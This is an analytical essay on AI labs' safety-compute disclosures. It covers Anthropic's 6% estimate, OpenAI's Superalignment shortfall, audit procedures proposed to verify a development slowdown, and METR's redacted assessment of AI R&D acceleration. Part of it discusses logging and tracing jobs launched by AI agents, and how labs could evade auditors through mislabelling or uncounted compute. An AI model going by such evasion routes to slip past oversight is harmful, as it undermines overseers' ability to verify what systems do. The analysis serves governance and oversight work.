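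For the July 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute had seven outside experts grade nine companies using 37 indicators. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The indicators include a company's technical safety research, its whistleblowing policies and whether it engages with the survey, but not its safety headcount or compute share. Google DeepMind returned the survey without a staffing figure, and the indicators give it little reason to supply one next time. Adding staffing as an indicator would be an easy improvement.

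### What job-seekers can learn

Leike described Superalignment as an effective retention tool, which suggests that a lab can benefit from a safety commitment whether or not it delivers the resources. Staff who care about safety have a reason to stay if their employer has a prominent safety team and has promised it a fifth of its compute. This is the judgement of one person who had resigned in protest, and he didn't say who had stayed because of the team. Still, as the team's co-leader, he was well placed to know why people stayed.

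Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, took Leike's move from OpenAI to nearly the same job at Anthropic as a sign that a demonstrated commitment to safety might become more important in the competition for researchers, alongside access to chips and pay packages reportedly worth up to $10 million. Anthropic had benefited most so far. The argument is plausible, but it rests on a few prominent moves by people who already knew OpenAI from the inside. Leike already knew that his team was short of chips, while an outside applicant might need a published compute share to find that out.

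Private conversations are a natural substitute, but they can give a very different picture. In a comment on *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, the post that launched the site, one person reported hearing OpenAI employees complain that Superalignment had too much compute and they had too little. The commenter added that members of the team described their compute as a real strategic asset. This is hard to reconcile with the later reports of refused requests and a share of 1 or 2%. Both could be true, since a small team can have plenty of compute per person and still get far less than its employer promised. But an applicant who had talked only to the colleagues who complained would have been badly misinformed.

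Job boards have to decide what counts as a safety job, and critics have attacked 80,000 Hours for how it does so. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* describes its author's complaint to 80,000 Hours staff that the job board listed positions at OpenAI and Anthropic under "AI Safety". It says that some of the jobs looked more like policy lobbying or engineering support, and that the board didn't warn applicants about the companies' risky past behaviour. Part of this is a disagreement about whether anyone should work at these companies, which no headcount could settle. The complaint about labels is easier to resolve. If a board files a lobbying job under safety, applicants get the wrong idea of the work, and anyone who uses the listings to estimate safety hiring will get too high a number.

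Labs also make their own case to candidates. In *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, the team says it has "substantial amounts of compute" and that people are by far its biggest bottleneck. For a researcher, this would be much better than the situation at Superalignment, whose staff were in place but lacked chips. But the claim comes from a recruitment post, and OpenAI's 2023 announcement sounded at least as generous.

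A candidate can test such claims by asking how many people the safety team had a year ago, under the same definition, and how many of them are still there. On compute, the Superalignment case suggests asking who decides on the team's requests between budget meetings, how many they have refused recently, and whether the team gets current chips or old ones. Someone who has just left the team is likely to answer more frankly than a recruiter, unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company, so it also helps to ask whether the lab uses such agreements.

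## Labs publishing compute figures, and proposals to audit them

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July had gone to safety research. The senators had tried to get the same kind of figure from OpenAI. In the same post, Anthropic also reported measurements of how much of its research is done by AI and how well it oversees its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks largely on their own).

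The post came days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading labs to slow down together. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic included compute because AI development depends mainly on it, so the way a lab divides it shows where the lab is putting its effort. Anthropic also called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, which would make it useful for policing a slowdown. EconoTimes adds that Anthropic discussed possible rules, such as reserving compute for safety or limiting the share that AI research agents can use. Anthropic expects its own numbers to change if the labs coordinate.

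### What the 6% covers

Anthropic defined safety work narrowly. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home) reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic left out work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute that runs its misuse classifiers. Anthropic therefore called the 6% share a conservative estimate. It added that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure the company's total effort on safety.

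A safety team might reasonably use a small share of a lab's compute, since studying a finished model generally takes far fewer chips than training it did. But it might also use few chips because managers turn down its requests, as they reportedly did with OpenAI's Superalignment team. The compute share would look the same in both cases.

The estimate also covers only one week. If safety used 6 of a lab's 100 units of research compute that week, and a new training run then raised the total to 150, safety's share would fall from 6% to 4% even though the amount of compute it used hadn't changed.

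Press accounts disagree about what a second figure in the post, 12%, measures. IT之家 reports that it is safety's share of the compute used for research done by AI, which would mean that Anthropic's AI agents devote twice as large a share of their compute to safety as the company as a whole does. EconoTimes reports that research done by AI took up 12% of all research compute. If so, the figure does not measure safety's share.

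Anthropic itself chose the definition, categorized the work and did the counting. IT之家 reports that the company describes the measurements as prototypes and accepts that comparing labs would require a common method and independent checks.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that a new monitoring system adds about 20% to compute costs. The 20% is relative to the work the system monitors, not to the lab's total compute. If a lab uses 100 units of compute and monitors 30 of them, the monitoring takes another 6 units, or just under 6% of the new total of 106. Those 6 units run a safeguard, which Anthropic's definition of safety research would probably exclude. The two labs' percentages therefore don't show that OpenAI gives safety research more than three times the share that Anthropic does.

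### Why a slowdown would need audited figures

The AI Futures Project, a research group, wants every frontier lab to publish its compute split and have outsiders check it. Lifland argued for this on 10 November 2026, calling it "verified compute allocation disclosures" and stating "medium" confidence. A week later Larsen and Dean set out a procedure.

Lifland's main reason is that a lab could break almost any pacing rule on unmonitored chips, even a rule that doesn't mention compute. If a rule made labs wait three months before using a new model internally, an auditor would have to confirm that none of the lab's internal jobs were running the model and that the lab wasn't getting the same help through another company's model. If a rule made labs seek approval for large training runs, the auditor would have to rule out an unapproved run in an undeclared data centre.

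Lifland also argues that delaying training runs is not enough. While a lab waits for approval, its researchers can keep improving their algorithms and data, building up a "software overhang" of unused improvements. When the run goes ahead, the lab can apply them all at once, and capabilities may jump. Before then, China might steal the improvements, or they might spread to other developers. Preventing the overhang requires slowing the research itself, most obviously by limiting its compute.

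This is a good argument for measuring capabilities research but a weaker one for measuring safety research, because a cap on capabilities compute slows a lab equally whether the freed chips go to safety, go to customers or sit idle. The safety share is close to a by-product of the proposal, which affects how precisely the auditors would measure it.

### From the log to the public report

Under Larsen and Dean's procedure, a lab first logs everything it runs. Each entry records the chip-hours, chip type and time. Entries for research jobs also list the owner, code and datasets. They link each job to any agent that started it and to any jobs and agents it started, so an auditor could trace an experiment that no human launched directly. When a model answers a customer or an employee, the entry lists the account and the model, and includes a transcript unless the lab has agreed not to keep one.

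The lab then adds up the hours, converting them to a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, because chips differ in speed. This conversion would have exposed the problem Superalignment's researchers reportedly had with OpenAI's oldest cluster. AI classifiers and human reviewers separate capabilities work from everything else. The lab also estimates how much compute was idle, including spare machines and racks it hasn't started using.

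Next the lab publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks, along with the conversion ratios, its method and an estimate of the error rate. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classified as not adding to capabilities. Projects that use more compute are more likely to be in the sample.

Such a sample would catch a large mislabelled project more reliably than a small one. If a capabilities project used 10% of the compute in the non-capabilities category, 30 draws would pick it at least once about 96% of the time. For a project that used 2%, the chance is about 45%, rising to 70% over two reports if the project is still running. Even when a mislabelled project is drawn, readers have to recognise it from a description that the lab presumably wrote itself.

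Finally, an outside auditor would verify the report. Larsen and Dean also want labs to publish it somewhere that false statements carry a penalty. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, then move to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. They expect a chief executive and board would then do a lot of their own checking to avoid signing something false.

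Their sample disclosure, for a hypothetical lab that is not slowing down, looks like this:

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results fed back into training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The 2% has its own row because this compute both serves paying customers and produces training data. The lab runs a model for a customer, then trains on the output or a paraphrase of it. When Larsen and Dean compare this lab with one that has slowed down, they count the 2% as capabilities research, which brings the capabilities total to 66%.

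If all of the "other research" is safety work, then as calculated earlier, safety gets 4% of all compute, 5.9% of research compute (4 ÷ 68), or 8% of all compute if the classifiers are included. A lab that wanted the largest defensible number could count the classifiers as both research and safety and report 11% (8 ÷ 72).

The 5.9% is the best comparison for Anthropic's 6%, because both exclude classifiers and are shares of research compute. Safety's share of all Anthropic's compute depends on how much of the total goes to research. If research took between half and three-quarters, safety's share would be between 3% and 4.5%.

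### Work that serves both purposes

Treating all of the "other research" as safety is generous, because the category covers any research with minimal effects on capabilities, which could include ordinary product development. But the 64% for capabilities may also include a good deal of safety work, because Larsen and Dean count research as capabilities if it has any positive effect on them, whatever it does for safety. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, can make it both safer and more useful.

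Westover and Sheffield wrote their definition of "capabilities activities" for the same purpose and wanted it to meet three criteria. First, restricting the activities it covers should substantially slow AI progress. Second, the restriction should still slow progress when companies reframe their work to escape the label. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply the definition, even where they disagree about how much a given project helps capabilities.

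They note that defining everything an AI company does as capabilities work would pass all three tests. They reject this definition because it would leave labs no exempt compute for safety, and because they want outsiders to keep their access to the models, which spreads power and knowledge of what AI can do. Their own definition therefore exempts "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", among other things, though they would consider dropping those exemptions if they prove too hard to judge. They are also not very concerned with how the definition treats work that uses very little compute, so researchers using only a few chips can probably ignore it.

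How a lab classifies dual-purpose work can change its reported safety share more than any real shift in its priorities is likely to. Suppose that 10 of the 64 points of capabilities research in the sample disclosure also serve safety. If the lab counts them as capabilities, safety gets 5.9% of research compute. If it counts them as safety, the share is 14 ÷ 68, or about 21%, and the lab could announce that it had met a 20% target without changing its research.

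A strict definition of safety work seems better for a published figure. Labs are likely to overstate their safety work, since doing so makes them look responsible and could help them escape a cap on capabilities research. Anthropic deserves credit for excluding dual-purpose work. But once a cap is in force, a strict definition would count safety work toward the cap if it also improves models. Researchers may then avoid that work, some of which could be the most useful safety work available.

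### Wrong categories and missing chips

A lab's published split can mislead mainly by putting work in the wrong category or by leaving compute out of the count. Suppose the lab in the sample disclosure also rented 20 units of outside compute for capabilities research and didn't report them. Safety's true share of research compute would be 4 ÷ 88, or 4.5%, instead of the published 5.9%, even if every entry in the log were accurate. Lifland therefore gives the auditor two tasks, which are to check that the compute the auditor can see is used as the lab claims and to check that the lab has no other compute.

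Larsen and Dean are especially worried about both problems because they can occur without anyone lying. Staff who know that management wants a low capabilities figure can convince themselves that a favourable label is accurate, or move a job to a supplier whose chips nobody counts. Larsen and Dean recommend that each report state that the company is doing neither. An executive would then have to sign a specific claim that could turn out to be false, which is harder to do casually than approving a percentage. Executives could still deceive the auditor, and employees could still deceive the executives.

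They also concede that the basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, since labs would then have much more to gain by cheating. They estimate that extra auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure. The match with Anthropic's 6% is a coincidence. If they mean 6% of all compute, an audit could confirm that capabilities research takes roughly 64%, but not that safety gets 4%, because the possible error is larger than safety's share. To check the safety figure, an auditor would probably have to examine the safety projects directly, which is feasible if there are few of them.

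### What METR was allowed to check

Anthropic has already let one outside group examine its research in some depth. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the project took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, and drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising either.

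METR's staff were therefore working with Anthropic's data when the company published the 6%. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from METR saying that the data included training compute for each area of research. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had also planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety, but that Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Bot Mutiny is a little-known site and gives no reason for the decision, so the claim needs some caution. If the report is correct, METR came close to auditing the split behind the 6%, and Anthropic was able to stop the audit.

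According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could also redact anything METR planned to publish that wasn't already public. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said the details "could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

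In August, Brinsa writes, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. In a private version of that report, which METR could read but the public could not, Anthropic put its central estimate just under 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate but more reassuring than the private text. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

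A compute audit should be easier to publish than METR's assessment. An auditor could confirm that safety received 6% of research compute without describing any experiments, whereas METR needed secret research results to support its main conclusion. Keeping the auditor independent would be harder. METR depends on labs for access, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. One member of METR's team also received a job offer from Anthropic during talks about a role, but declined it. METR disclosed the conflict in its report, and a colleague without a conflict reviewed the person's work. Financial auditors face similar pressures, but a company usually can't exclude part of its accounts once an audit is under way.

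In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation to require testing, auditing, and evaluators who work inside the labs with employee-like access, alongside limits on the pace of development. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. In its September post, it said that evaluators from several organisations would monitor metrics like those it had just published. That would give them a reason to examine the compute split, which METR reportedly had to leave aside.
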